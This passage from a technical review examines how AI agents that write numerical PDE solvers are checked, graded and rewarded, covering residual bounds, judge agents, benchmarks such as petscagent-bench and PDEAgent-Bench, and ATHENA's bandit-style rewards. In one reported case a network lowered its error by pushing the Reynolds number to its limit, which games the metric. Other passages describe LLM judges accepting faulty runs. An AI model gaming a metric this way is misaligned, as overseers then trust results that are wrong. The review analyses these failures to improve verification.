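Suppose a program for the rod solves −2u″ = f instead of −u″ = f. Its midpoint temperatures are 0.5041, 0.5010 and 0.5003. The observed order is the expected 2, and the estimated remaining error is 0.0003. The actual error is 0.4997, nearly 2,000 times larger. As with the missing factor of π, refinement cannot reveal that the program is solving the wrong problem. The theorem of Lax and Richtmyer does not rule out this error either, because it assumes that the scheme approximates the right equation.

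Whether another check finds the mistake depends on where that check gets its equation.

| Check | Result for the faulty solver |
|---|---|
| Well-posedness | Passes, since −2u″ = f is also well-posed |
| Grid refinement | Passes, with order 2 |
| Residual, using the program's own −2u″ | Passes, at 0.8% for h = 0.1 and shrinking |
| Residual, using a separately written −u″ | Fails, at 50% |
| Heat balance, using the program's own conductivity | Passes |
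| Heat balance, using the correct conductivity | Fails, with half the heat missing |
| Manufactured solution, with f derived from −u″ | Fails, with a 50% error |

*AutoNumerics* requires each generated solver to compute and return its own residual. This is a weakness because, if the model misread the equation when it wrote the solver, it will probably make the same mistake in the residual.

Competent analysts don't rely on refinement alone, and their other reference-free checks seem to me able to catch coding mistakes. A residual computed by a separate program would reveal the error immediately. Analysts can also run the solver on a manufactured solution before using it on the real problem, which borrows a known answer only to test the code. But all these checks assume that somebody has written down the correct equation independently of the solver. If the system misunderstood the user and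 wrote −2u″ = f in its plan, every check based on that plan would pass, including the manufactured solution, because the system would derive its heat supply from the wrong equation.

### A tiny residual and a large error

The residual can mislead even when it uses the right equation. Take two separate metal blocks. One loses 1 watt for each degree above the room's temperature, and the other, which is extremely well insulated, loses a millionth of a watt. If the heaters supply 1 watt and a millionth of a watt, both blocks settle at one degree above the room. In matrix form,

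A = diag(1, 10⁻⁶), f = (1, 10⁻⁶), u = (1, 1).

Suppose a program returns û = (1, 0), leaving the insulated block at room temperature. The residual is (0, 10⁻⁶), so the equations balance to within a millionth of a watt, but the insulated block's temperature is wrong by one degree.

The bounds that link the two are

‖e‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖ and ‖e‖/‖u‖ ≤ κ ‖r‖/‖f‖, with κ = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖.

Here ‖A⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which solving the equations can magnify a change in f, and κ is the condition number. Both equal 10⁶ in this example. The first bound therefore allows an error of 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1, which equals the actual error. The second allows a relative error of 1, and the actual relative error is 0.71.

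Estimating ‖A⁻¹‖ would expose the problem by showing that a residual of 10⁻⁶ guarantees almost nothing about the error. So would changing the second heater by a millionth of a watt and solving again, because the temperature would move by a full degree. Tightening the limit on the residual to 10⁻¹² would force the error below 10⁻⁶. The fault arguably lies in reading the residual without the error bound that ‖A⁻¹‖ gives, rather than in the residual check itself.

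A small residual can guarantee a small error even when the condition number is large. With h = 0.001, the matrix for the rod has a condition number of about 400,000, but its ‖A⁻¹‖ is only about 0.1, so a residual of 10⁻⁶ means an error of at most about 10⁻⁷. However, ‖A⁻¹‖ can be hard to estimate well for a large or nonlinear problem.

### How many silent failures the checks remove

Yang tested whether automating these checks helps in practice. One agent in the system turns the user's request into a written specification of the region, equations, boundary conditions, initial conditions, quantities to report and required accuracy. Before any solver runs, a second agent, the Judge, checks for five kinds of fault: inconsistent units, missing or incompatible boundary and initial data, ill-posed problems or unstable schemes, misclassified problems, and calculations that would require too much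 computation. If a check fails, the system redesigns its plan, up to three times, or rejects the problem. After the run, the Judge checks the solution for broken conservation laws, lost symmetry, impossible values such as negative concentrations, and large residuals.

The study covered 134 cases across 12 scientific fields. Twelve were problems Yang had used to design the checks, 72 came from 12 outside scientists' own research, and 50 were deliberately difficult. Yang counted a result as a silent failure if it looked correct but missed the required accuracy when compared with an expert's solution. The Judge works without reference solutions, but measuring its failure rate required them.

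| Checks applied | Silent failures among 134 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 56 (42%) |
| Five checks before the run | 8 (6%) |
| The same, plus the audit afterwards | 2 (1.5%) |

On the 72 outside problems, the number of correct solutions rose from 38 to 64. Of the other eight, the Judge correctly rejected three as ill-posed and rejected two more because the request was ambiguous. Two ran out of memory and one gave a wrong answer. The check for well-posedness and stability mattered most, and without it only 50 problems were solved correctly. The benefit was largest on the 24 research-level problems, where correct solutions rose from 7 to 19.

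The two remaining failures came from problems with more than one solution. One involved a buckling column. Under a heavy enough load the column can bend, but the equations also allow it to stay straight in an unstable equilibrium. The straight solution can have zero residual and pass every refinement test even though a real column would bend. Yang suggests changing the load by 5% and solving again to see whether the answer changes abruptly, but has not yet tried this.

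The deliberately difficult cases included some similar to both worked examples. Among 20 problems with subtle mathematical flaws, the Judge's first checks wrongly accepted two with condition numbers above 10¹², but later steps caught both. Among 20 vague or incomplete requests, the system wrote the wrong equations for four. The Judge detected all four errors because the units didn't match or a parameter had an impossible value. A stray factor of 2 causes neither symptom, so these checks could well have missed −2u″ = f.

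The 1.5% figure is probably optimistic. Yang is the sole author and founded the company developing the system, although an independent coordinator managed the 72 outside problems. The paper's text counts two failures that the audit missed, but its list of difficult cases shows three. Even two failures in 134 cases would be statistically compatible with a rate of about 5%. None of this would explain a fall from 56 to two or three, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figure until someone else repeats the study.

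### Judging by pictures or by fixed rules

Some faults are easier to see in a picture than in a log. The system described by Somasekharan and colleagues plots the computed flow and passes the plots to a model that can read images. The model first checks whether the plots are legible, then whether the flow has the expected features and matches the request. In a study of flow behind a step, this check flagged an error in the routine that measures where the flow rejoins the wall. The routine had returned the same negative distance, to four decimal places, for three turbulence models. The system then declined to rank the turbulence models.

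To test the image check, Somasekharan and colleagues took four simulations that had passed every check and made four faulty versions of each: one with missing output, one with a result of the wrong size, one with data replaced by zeros, and one that stopped too early. The solver-level checks don't detect such faults. The image check caught 14 of the 16, missing two that had stopped too early.

The check also flagged all four unaltered simulations, for a total of 18 of 20 cases. A check that flagged everything would have caught all 16 faults. The paper attributes the false alarms to the test setup, in which the written request mentioned outputs that the figures did not show. That may be right, but the same mismatch could have triggered some of the 14 correct detections. In actual use, the check caught a smaller share, 7 of 21 silent failures.

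Stopping a simulation too early is a hard fault to see. In Oza and colleagues' simulation of turbulent flow around a cube, the drag had settled to within 0.1%, and images of the sideways velocity at successive times looked almost identical. But the average size of the sideways force more than doubled between the first and second halves of the final period, so the flow was still developing. A simple numerical rule rejects this run, though Oza and colleagues wrote it after seeing the data.

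Their system uses rules of this kind. It handles two declared families of problems, flow through a nozzle and supersonic flow over a step, and each family has a fixed list of checks with numerical limits. A language model interprets the request, reads the results and proposes what to do next, but only the fixed checks can accept a solution. The model doesn't write the numerical scheme. For the step problems, the system copies a tested recipe from the OpenFOAM package and confirms that the copy is unchanged, which makes a mistake like −2u″ = f unlikely.

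One of the nozzle runs shows why such checks can be useful even when an approximate answer is available. After one millisecond of simulated time, the conditions at the exit were within 0.7% of a simplified theory's predictions. But the inflow and outflow differed by 1.35%, above the 0.1% limit, so the system continued the simulation until the flow settled at six milliseconds. The settled flow in an identical run differed from the theory by up to 1.8%, so an evaluator who compared only with the theory would have preferred the unfinished run.

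Oza and colleagues also tested whether the language model could do the judging itself. They took the record of an accepted simulation and altered one diagnostic at a time, for example by marking the solver as not completed. Thirteen of these faults were visible in the data given to the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the model judged alone, it accepted 12 of those 13 faulty records in all three repeats, usually because the run had reached its planned end time. The system accepted none when the fixed checks made the decision.

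The language model tested was small and fast, and a stronger one might do better. The test also favours the fixed checks, since most of the planted faults changed a value that those checks read directly. The result is good evidence against letting this model overrule explicit diagnostics, but it doesn't measure how often the checks would miss an unanticipated fault. A simple rule with no language model reached the same verdicts as the full system.

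Fixed checks can be wrong or incomplete. In one session the system rejected a healthy simulation because its checker classified a routine start-up message as a fatal error. When a user asked whether a result depended on the mesh, the system solved the problem with 4,032 and then 16,128 cells, and both solutions passed. The model proposed accepting the result, but nobody had specified how much change between meshes was tolerable, so the system returned "inconclusive". That was the right answer, but a person has to supply much of the judgement in advance, because each new family of problems needs its own checks and limits. *AutoNumerics* will attempt almost any PDE, but with much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

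## Grading the method and combining the grades into a reward

A solver can match the data for the wrong reason. *ATHENA* (Toscano, Chen and Karniadakis, 2025) tested the system that preceded GRAFT-ATHENA on an inverse problem. From a few noisy velocity readings, the system had to recover the whole flow of a fluid in a square box with a moving lid, along with its Reynolds number, which is higher the less viscosity matters. One neural network reached a low error only by pushing the Reynolds number to the largest value the program allowed, which weakened the viscous term and made the equation easier to satisfy. The agents rejected this network and chose another, which led to an estimate of about 525, compared with the true value of 500.

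The error alone gave no reason to reject the first network. A comparison with the true Reynolds number would have exposed the fault, but nobody knows that number in a real inverse problem. This is the strongest argument for grading the method as well as the result.

A system that has to improve also learns little from a pass-or-fail grade. If its first five attempts all fail, a crash counts the same as a near miss, such as the *PDEAgent-Bench* submission that exceeded its error limit by 10%. Measuring the error separates those two, but it doesn't show whether a method has reached its best accuracy or could easily do better. In one ATHENA run, the relative error was only 10⁻⁷, but the Advisor sent the work back for twice as many iterations because the plotted error was still falling when training stopped.

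### Running the code and reading it

A reviewer who only reads code can approve a program that crashes. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the grader run the code first. PETSc is a library of more than 6,000 functions for solving equations on parallel computers. In the paper's benchmark, petscagent-bench, the agent under test receives a problem in ordinary language and returns a program, usually in C. A separate evaluator agent compiles, runs and times the program, and applies 14 checks in three stages.

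The first four checks are gates. The program must compile, finish without crashing, avoid memory errors and follow the basic rules for calling PETSc. If it fails any of these, it scores zero and the evaluation stops.

Next come accuracy and runtime. If ε is the relative error against a reference answer, the accuracy score is

s = e^(−ε/0.001).

The correct rod solver would score 0.0003 at h = 0.1, 0.13 at h = 0.05 and 0.60 at h = 0.025. The scoring gives partial credit but is strict, since an error of 1% gets almost nothing. A runtime of up to half a second gets full marks, one second gets 0.8 and four seconds gets 0.2.

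The last eight checks concern quality. A language model grades readability, style, documentation, the choice of algorithm, the choice of solver and general good practice, in some cases with help from automatic tools. Fixed rules cover error handling and whether the code suits parallel computers.

The evaluator sorts the checks into five categories and takes a weighted average of the category scores, from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the range of scores that Zhang and colleagues report for programs that passed the gates.

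| Category | Weight | Main basis | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 35% | Error against a reference answer | 33–76 |
| Library conventions | 20% | Fixed rules and a language model | 67 at most |
| Performance | 15% | Measured runtime | 86–100 |
| Code quality | 15% | Language model | 79–83 |
| Algorithmic appropriateness | 15% | Language model | 75–81 |

Within a category, each check counts in proportion to a confidence value. For the language-model checks, the model also outputs this value. If it scores readability 0.9 with confidence 0.9 and documentation 0.5 with confidence 0.5, the weighted average is 0.76, compared with an unweighted average of 0.70.

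The descriptions of the benchmark's six problems deliberately leave out facts that an expert would infer. One problem is stiff, meaning some quantities change far faster than others and simple time-stepping methods need extremely small steps. The description doesn't mention this, so the agent has to notice it and pick a suitable method. Where PETSc's public tutorials contain a similar problem, Zhang and colleagues changed the benchmark's version so that a memorised solution would not work. For example, the tutorials solve Darcy flow with finite differences, but the benchmark requires finite elements.

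### What pass/fail tests miss

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, all of which have since been superseded. They ran the test three times, giving each model one attempt per problem in each run and no feedback, for 54 attempts. Claude averaged 39.0, Gemini 38.9 and GPT-5.2 32.6. Twenty-five attempts scored zero because the program didn't compile or crashed, and 13 scored above 80. No model produced a working program for the hardest problem, a two-dimensional viscous flow.

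Outdated error handling is the clearest fault that a pass/fail test would miss. PETSc functions return an error code, which the calling program should check. In 2022 PETSc introduced a new command for checking it and advised against the old one. The models often wrote programs that compiled, ran and gave the right answer but used the old command. Of the 29 programs that passed the gates, 20 scored exactly 0.30 for error handling, but a pass/fail test would have recorded the accurate ones as complete successes.

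This finding is useful to people who maintain PETSc code, but it has little to do with whether the solver is numerically sound, since the old command still works. A fixed rule caught the problem, so the finding also isn't evidence that language models are good judges of code.

The separate grades are more useful for showing that code can have good style without good numerics. On an easy problem about moving data between processors, Claude wrote otherwise high-quality code that crashed in all three attempts. On the stiff problem, Gemini's code was clean and well organised, but it set the error tolerances too loosely and gave inaccurate answers. Ordinary tests would have caught both failures, but the grades add some information about the remedy. Zhang and colleagues expect up-to-date documentation to fix the error-handling habit, but not a failure to match the tolerances to the problem.

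### Choosing a method as a bandit problem

ATHENA uses its grades to decide what to try next. Toscano and colleagues describe this as a contextual bandit problem, a standard model of learning by trial and error named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts and, after each turn, learns only what the chosen machine paid. The gambler must choose between playing the best machine so far and risking money on others that may pay more.

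In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also gets some information before each choice. For a doctor choosing between treatments, the patient's age and symptoms are the context, the treatment is the action, and the patient's recovery is the reward. The doctor never finds out how the same patient would have done on another treatment.

In ATHENA, the context is the problem and the record of earlier attempts, and the action is a plan for a numerical method. The Advisor assigns the reward after studying the plots and logs from the run.

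The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time:

Regret = expected value of Σ (R* − Rₜ),

where R* is the average reward of the best action and Rₜ is the reward of attempt t. Suppose the best method would earn 90 on average and the first four attempts earn 40, 70, 90 and 90. The regret is 50 + 20 = 70. If every later attempt also earns 90, the total stays at 70, and the regret per attempt shrinks towards zero.

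For this to happen, the maximum reward has to be attainable. Rounding error usually prevents a residual of exactly zero, so ATHENA gives full marks for precision once the error falls below a meaningful threshold, such as 10⁻³.

ATHENA departs from the textbook model in two ways. First, experts fixed its rule for choosing actions in advance through prompts and code templates, so the system doesn't learn the rule. Toscano and colleagues aim for each attempt to earn, on average, at least as much reward as the one before, but they don't prove that it will. Second, and more importantly, ATHENA's agents award part of the reward themselves, whereas a slot machine pays out real money. The system therefore can't distinguish a grading mistake from a method that is actually good or bad.

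### What goes into the reward

Both systems use a scale from 0 to 100. Toscano and colleagues list accuracy, efficiency, details and optimality as the four axes for GRAFT-ATHENA. They say these are inherited from ATHENA, but the ATHENA paper lists integrity instead of efficiency. Their full breakdown for one GRAFT-ATHENA run, a simulation of the Apollo capsule entering the atmosphere at ten times the speed of sound, has five parts.

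| Part of the reward | ATHENA, maximum | GRAFT-ATHENA's Apollo run |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 35 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 35 | 25 |
| Details | 15 | 15 |
| Efficiency | none | 20 |
| Optimality | 15 | 15 |

In ATHENA, integrity means that the code runs and its output can be interpreted. Accuracy covers the size of the error and whether the solution respects the constraints. ATHENA deducts marks under details for local faults, such as false ripples near a sharp front, and gives higher marks for optimality when the solution takes little computation. In GRAFT-ATHENA, the weights and formulas depend on the type of problem, and the system keeps them in its run logs.

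GRAFT-ATHENA calculates the accuracy score from the relative L2 error, and one component of the details score from whether the residual has levelled off. Language-model agents in the Advisor team score the rest of the reward against a rubric for that type of problem, with no human involved during the run.

The Apollo run scored 100 out of 100. The agents looked for nine kinds of failure, including crashes, smeared features and unphysical pressures, and found none. But Toscano and colleagues report no reference solution for this flow, so it isn't clear how the system arrived at full marks for accuracy. For physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equation, the paper equates the reward with the relative L2 error. But a good run has a small error and needs a large reward, so there must be a conversion between the two that the paper does not give.

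Adding up the parts can also reward a run that gets the wrong answer. Under ATHENA's weights, a run with no marks for accuracy could still earn 65, or 75 with the maximums from the Apollo run. A petscagent-bench program that passed the gates and was perfect except for a completely wrong answer would score at least 65. A wrong answer would probably lose marks elsewhere too, but the scoring doesn't guarantee it. An accuracy gate like the one in *PDEAgent-Bench* would stop wrong answers from earning these scores, but it would again treat near misses as failures.

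### Scoring a run against similar problems

GRAFT-ATHENA finds the most similar problems in its memory and scores each axis against what those runs achieved, rather than using one fixed standard for all problems. If a similar problem took an hour, it scores the new run's time against about an hour.

There is a strong case for setting the error threshold separately for each problem. On a standard version of Burgers' equation, the system's error was around 10⁻⁹, so a threshold of 10⁻³ would be far too easy. In another study, the system reconstructed the flow of fluid around blood vessels in a mouse's brain from noisy tracks of drifting particles. Its error was about 30%, similar to earlier published results on the same data, so that run would have failed a fixed threshold of 10⁻³ however good the method was. *PDEAgent-Bench* bases its error limits on a baseline for the same reason, although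 its baseline solves the identical problem.

GRAFT-ATHENA measures similarity by describing each problem as a set of choices from a tree of categories, such as equation type, number of dimensions and boundary conditions. The similarity of two problems is the number of choices they share divided by the number of different choices across both. If each problem has 12 choices and they share 10, there are 14 different choices and the similarity is 10/14 ≈ 0.71.

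The closest match for the Apollo capsule was a supersonic flow past a cylinder, also with a similarity of 0.71, which seems a sensible comparison. The system matched a simulation of diseased red blood cells to a simple channel flow with the same similarity. The blood cell and channel problems appear to have much in common, but the standard for a good result in one may be of little use in judging the other.

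### How a reward steers later proposals

To favour methods that earned high rewards before, GRAFT-ATHENA gives each similar run in memory a weight

w = σ(s) × r/100, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−7(s − 0.55))).

Here, s is the similarity and r is the stored reward. The function σ rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1. It equals one half at the midpoint, s = 0.55, and the slope of 7 sets how sharply it rises.

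For s = 0.71, the exponent is −7 × 0.16 = −1.12, and σ is 0.75. A run with a reward of 90 therefore has a weight of 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68, and a run with a reward of 20 has one of about 0.15. At a similarity of 0.44, like that of the third-closest match for the Burgers problem, σ is only 0.32, so even a perfect run would have a weight below a third.

When the system reaches a decision, such as which time-stepping scheme to use, each of these runs votes for the option it used. The system then mixes the votes with an even split between all the options, and relies more on the votes when their average weight is high. If there are two options, A and B, and each of n past runs used one of them, the probability of A is

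P(A) = (sum of the weights of runs that used A)/n + (1 − average weight)/2.

The table applies this formula to past runs that all have a similarity of 0.71.

| Runs in memory | Weights | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 50% |
| A with reward 20 | 0.15 | 58% |
| A with reward 90 | 0.68 | 84% |
| A with reward 20, B with reward 60 | 0.15 and 0.45 | 42% |
| A with reward 90, B with reward 60 | 0.68 and 0.45 | 56% |

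Suppose method A deserved 20 but the Advisor gave it 90. If A is the only method in memory, the probability that the system chooses it on the next similar problem rises from 58% to 84%. If memory also contains a run in which B earned 60, the false reward switches the system's preference from B to A, the worse method.

In the second row, a single bad run with method A makes the system more likely to choose A than if it had never tried it. The weights can't be negative, so a failure counts as weak support. Toscano and colleagues acknowledge that a low reward reinforces a method only slightly and provides no explicit evidence against it. This does less harm within a single problem, because the system keeps a list of failed configurations and avoids repeating them, but it clears that list before the next problem.

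Other information can override these probabilities. Rules taken from a solver's documentation can force or forbid an option regardless of the votes. The agent that proposes a method follows the probabilities by default, but may depart from them if the documentation contains a more specific hint. It did so in the Apollo run. Past runs pointed towards solvers for compressible flow, but according to a hint, the standard way of handling shocks could crash at the capsule's nose, so the agent switched to a method that keeps pressure and density positive.

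Even so, a false reward could have a lasting effect. Each new memory entry requires a full run, which can take hours or days, so the memory fills slowly and each entry has a lot of influence.

### How far to trust the grades

The judge may miss the same errors that the agent makes. For example, a model that learned an outdated command from old programs may not flag it when another program uses it. Developers can reduce this risk by using fixed rules wherever possible, as petscagent-bench does for error handling, or by using different models as agent and judge, as ATHENA does. ATHENA also has critic agents that can reject a plan before the system writes any code.

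Zhang and colleagues checked for this kind of bias. GPT-5.2 graded every program, including its own, and still came last. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the programs from one run. For the 12 programs that had passed the gates, the overall scores from the two judges differed by 1.1 points on average and by 4.5 at most. Language-model grades make up only a little over a third of the overall score, so a 1.1-point difference there corresponds to a difference of about 3 points in the grades.

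This is good agreement, and it makes simple favouritism unlikely. But two models trained on much the same text could give the same wrong grades. A comparison with human PETSc experts would be a better test, which Zhang and colleagues call an important next step. Until then, they advise against treating the grades as ground truth.

An episode from Toscano and colleagues shows how a judge can reject a good method because its settings were poor. ATHENA was solving a form of Burgers' equation with no viscosity, whose solution develops a sharp jump. It represented the solution with sine waves, which tend to produce ripples near a jump, and its error got no lower than 1.35 × 10⁻³. A researcher suggested wavelets, which are short, localised waves. The first attempt had an error of 16.8%, and the Advisor declared the idea disproven. The researcher kept the wavelets, raised their frequency and had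 the program reduce an artificial viscosity more gradually and to a lower final value. The error fell to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter of the lowest error ATHENA had reached alone.

The weights are another weak point, because no theory justifies counting correctness for 35% and readable code for part of another 15%. Zhang and colleagues answer that the weights express a policy, that users can change them, and that the category scores matter more than the total. This is reasonable for a benchmark whose scores people read, but it doesn't help a system like GRAFT-ATHENA, which needs a single number to weight its memory.

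GRAFT-ATHENA uses a different rubric to rank ways of reformulating a problem before it chooses a solver, and one of these rankings shows how much the weights and grades matter. For Burgers' equation, the rubric ranked a fairly standard neural network above one built on a spectral method, which represents the solution as a sum of sine waves. The user overruled this ranking. The ranking agent then concluded that it had graded the spectral option too harshly on how well it combines with other techniques, giving 0.30 when at least 0.70 was fair. That item has a weight of 0.05, so raising the grade to 0.70 adds only 0.02 to the total, but according to the agent this was enough to reverse the ranking.

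So the two options were practically tied, but the rubric listed one as the winner. It isn't clear that the user's choice was more accurate. The standard network reached a lower error on a harder version of the equation than the spectral network did in its first two runs.

Scoring against similar problems also means that weak results in memory lower the standard for new runs. If the system's earlier attempts at similar problems all had errors of 10%, a new run with an error of 10% earns a good reward. It then enters the memory and counts in favor of the same method next time. Once someone finds a method with an error of 0.1%, another run at 10% would score badly, but the old one would keep its high reward. The formula for w treats the two rewards as comparable, although the system awarded them by different standards.

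Toscano and colleagues partly address this. When no past problem is close, the weights are small and the system chooses more evenly between methods. This protects the proposal, but they describe no similar safeguard for the grade. They say that the memory works poorly with few entries, that the agents still depend on a language model's judgement, and that the system needs stronger independent critics. They also note that a growing memory doesn't guarantee better choices on every problem.

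Part of this looks fixable, because GRAFT-ATHENA stores each run's error and runtime with its reward and so could regrade old runs whenever better ones arrive. Toscano and colleagues don't describe it regrading runs.

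## Whether failures start in the choice of method or in the code

A solver can fail because the agent chose an unsuitable method, because the code implements the method incorrectly, or for both reasons. Researchers disagree about which is more common.

The argument that failures start in the code is based on how much debugging helps. In tests by Li and colleagues, debugging roughly doubled the share of programs that ran. On this view, most failures are ordinary programming mistakes that an agent will fix if it can run its code and try again.

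Dong and colleagues argue that many failures start in the choice of numerical method. An agent that responds to every failure by editing the program never re-examines that choice. If the agent chose the conjugate gradient method for the Helmholtz equation, correcting imports and array shapes won't make the solver converge.

Developers need to know whether failures start in the choice of method or in the code, because better documentation and debugging tools help with coding mistakes, while fixing poor choices of method requires more numerical knowledge. The answer also matters to users, who may not notice a badly chosen method as readily as a crash.

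### The gate that fails and the cause of the failure

*PDEAgent-Bench* sorts failures by the first gate a program fails. Execution failures are the largest group for most models and libraries. Almost all of DeepSeek V3.2's and Mini-SWE's failures are of this kind, but many of the stronger models' programs also fail at later gates. With Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran but were too inaccurate. With deal.II, 35.1% of its programs were accurate but too slow, more than the 32.3% that passed. For Claude Opus 4.7, 24.3% of deal.II programs were accurate but too slow.

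Either a poor choice of method or a coding mistake can cause a failure at any gate, so counting execution failures as coding mistakes and the rest as poor choices of method could misclassify some of them.

| Gate | A poor choice that fails it | A coding mistake that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A time step so long that the values overflow | A command that the library no longer has |
| Accuracy | A grid that is too coarse | A flipped sign in the equation |
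| Runtime | A much finer grid than the problem needs | Rebuilding the same matrix at every time step |

The benchmark's rules make it even harder to tell whether a failure started in the choice of method or in the code. A program that returns infinite or undefined values counts as an execution failure, and so does one that runs for more than 300 seconds, even if it would eventually have given an accurate answer.

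The cooling rod from earlier, with its time step of 0.006, shows how arbitrary the failure label can be. The zigzag grows from rounding error into the billions within 200 steps, so a program that stops there fails on accuracy. If the program keeps running, the numbers become too large for the computer to store after roughly 2,500 steps, and the same poor choice appears as an execution failure.

Some poor choices don't cause a failure. On the steady problems that DeepSeek V3.2 passed with DOLFINx, its solvers used about 173,000 unknowns on average, compared with 29,000 for Claude Opus 4.7. The two models passed different problems, so the comparison is rough, but *PDEAgent-Bench* interprets the difference as a sign that DeepSeek relied on brute force.

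### More attempts and a ready-made template

A better way to find the cause is to change one thing and see which failures disappear. *PDEAgent-Bench* did this in two experiments. One was the test in which GPT-5.4 had three attempts with feedback, and in the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a template containing the routine parts of the program. The table also gives each gain as a share of the original failures.

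| Library | GPT-5.4, one attempt | Three attempts | Failures removed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no template | With template | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLFINx | 46.0% | 59.8% | 26% | 54.1% | 56.3% | 5% |
| Firedrake | 38.0% | 43.7% | 9% | 32.4% | 35.3% | 4% |
| deal.II | 19.2% | 26.8% | 9% | 32.3% | 35.8% | 5% |

The paper concludes that feedback mainly repairs implementation errors, such as crashes and misused commands. Failures on viscous flow and on problems dominated by a strong current were hard to repair in a few rounds of feedback, and the paper attributes the remaining failures largely to numerical decisions.

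I think the feedback experiment supports a weaker conclusion. After a crash, the model received the error message, but after an accuracy failure the feedback could include the size of its error and advice to check the grid and the time step, so some of the repairs may have changed the method. The experiment also had no comparison with three attempts without feedback, so part of the gain may come from trying again.

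The failures that remained aren't necessarily failures of method either, because the feedback included only the first 2,000 characters of the model's previous program. GPT-5.4's answers in the single-attempt runs averaged about 1,800 tokens, probably around 6,000 characters. If its later programs were as long, the model often had to repair code that was mostly missing from the feedback.

The template supplied the imports, the outline of the time loop, and the code for reading the problem and writing the output. The model still had to choose the elements and the grid, state the equation in the form the library needs, impose the boundary conditions and configure the solver. The small gain shows that routine code was not Gemini's main difficulty, especially as the normal prompt already included a guide to the library. But the parts left to the model involve both choosing a method and coding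 it. A model may choose the right boundary condition and still implement it incorrectly in deal.II.

The template improved results overall but made them worse for some families of equations. The two experiments used different models, so the difference between their gains is not meaningful.

Claude Opus 4.7's uneven results on the 50 heat-flow problems shared by all three libraries seem to me more revealing. It solved at least 25 of them in Firedrake but failed the same ones in DOLFINx, and in deal.II it failed every problem it solved in Firedrake. The model could evidently find an adequate method for those problems, so a lack of numerical knowledge probably doesn't explain the failures. This isn't proof, because it may have chosen different settings in each library.

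### Giving the model a better method

The reaction–diffusion results of Li and colleagues point the other way. The equation in that test is

∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x² + ρu(1 − u),

where ν sets how fast the substance spreads and ρ how fast it reacts. Without the spreading term, the equation has an exact solution. After a time Δt, the value u becomes

u e^(ρΔt) / (1 − u + u e^(ρΔt)).

The hand-written solver alternates between this formula for the reaction and a numerical step for the spreading. The models' programs typically approximated both.

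Debugging and repeated sampling did not fix this. For six of the twelve models in the main results, the best of 32 programs had an error between 0.218 and 0.220. This suggests that those models were making much the same choice, in which case more samples would share the same weakness. The refinement step also helped little, lowering the best error in those results only from 0.0199 to 0.0174.

Giving o4-mini the exact formula in its prompt did help. The model was the same, so its coding ability had not changed, which is good evidence that the choice of method was limiting its performance on this equation. However, this is only one equation, and it has an unusually helpful shortcut.

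The same study shows why a higher share of running programs can be misleading. Li and colleagues removed parts of their procedure with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and measured the geometric mean error across the five families. The error was 0.149 with neither debugging nor repeated sampling, and 0.087 with debugging alone. Taking the best of 32 programs reduced it to 0.005. Debugging produced many more programs that ran, but most of the gain in accuracy came from having many to choose from. Those programs differed in both method and code, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

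### Testing the choice without the code

*SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the choice of method on its own by asking models to choose between explicit and implicit methods for ordinary differential equations. An explicit method computes the next value directly from the current one, while an implicit method has to solve an equation at each step. Each implicit step takes longer, but the method remains stable on stiff problems.

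The test equations look stiff but aren't. An example in the same style is

y′ = −[1000(t + 1)³ − 1000(t − 1)³ − 6000t² − 1999] y.

The bracket simplifies to 1, so the equation is y′ = −y. An explicit method is the right choice, even though the large numbers make the problem look stiff.

With a basic prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the correct method on 22% of the problems that required trigonometric identities. It chose correctly on all of them when the prompt told it to simplify first and gave numerical thresholds for stiffness. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, improved from 17% to 57%. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode was always right, even with the basic prompt. Gaonkar and colleagues conclude that the failing models mostly lacked guidance rather than knowledge.

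The test isolates the choice of method, but an explicit method is always the right answer, so a model that recommended one for every equation would score 100%. Adding some equations that really are stiff would fix this. A wrong choice here would also rarely ruin a solution, because an implicit method can solve y′ = −y well, only more slowly.

In a separate test, the models had to write a short program that called a ready-made solver. Gaonkar and colleagues held back 100 problems for testing and trained small models on 900 similar ones. The table shows how many test problems had each outcome.

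| Model | Did not run | Ran, error above 1% | Ran, error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 73 | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training | 3 | 12 | 85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79 | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B after training | 0 | 13 | 87 |

Training made 70 more of the Qwen model's programs run, and the number of accurate ones rose by 68. If the crashed programs had also used poor methods, many of the newly running ones should have been inaccurate. This favours the view that failures start in the code, at least for small models on simple equations. But the training examples also contained suitable choices of solver, so the models may have learned to choose methods as well as to write working code.

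The smallest Qwen model also shows that one of the two skills can improve without the other. Switching on its reasoning mode raised its score on the algebraic version of the stiffness test from 37% to 76%, but the share of its programs that ran stayed at 27%.

### Writing the method down before the code

Dong and colleagues designed their system, AutoPDE, to choose a method before writing any code. The agent first fills in a diagnosis card with the type of equation, its dominant physical effect and the expected difficulties. It then fills in a method card with the discretisation, the solver and any special treatment, using a library of notes on ten families of equations. After writing the program, it makes trial runs and adjusts the settings.

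The paper presents its procedure as a way to revise the method itself after a failure, but the changes it describes are more limited. If the error is too large, the agent refines the grid or uses higher-order elements. If the program is too slow, the agent simplifies the solve or loosens the tolerances. A final review corrects small coding mistakes and may not change the method.

AutoPDE runs on top of mini-SWE-agent, a plain coding scaffold, so comparing the two shows what AutoPDE's additions contribute. The comparison used 191 problems from a version of *PDEAgent-Bench*.

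| Model | Scaffold | Ran to completion | Passed | Passed, as a share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
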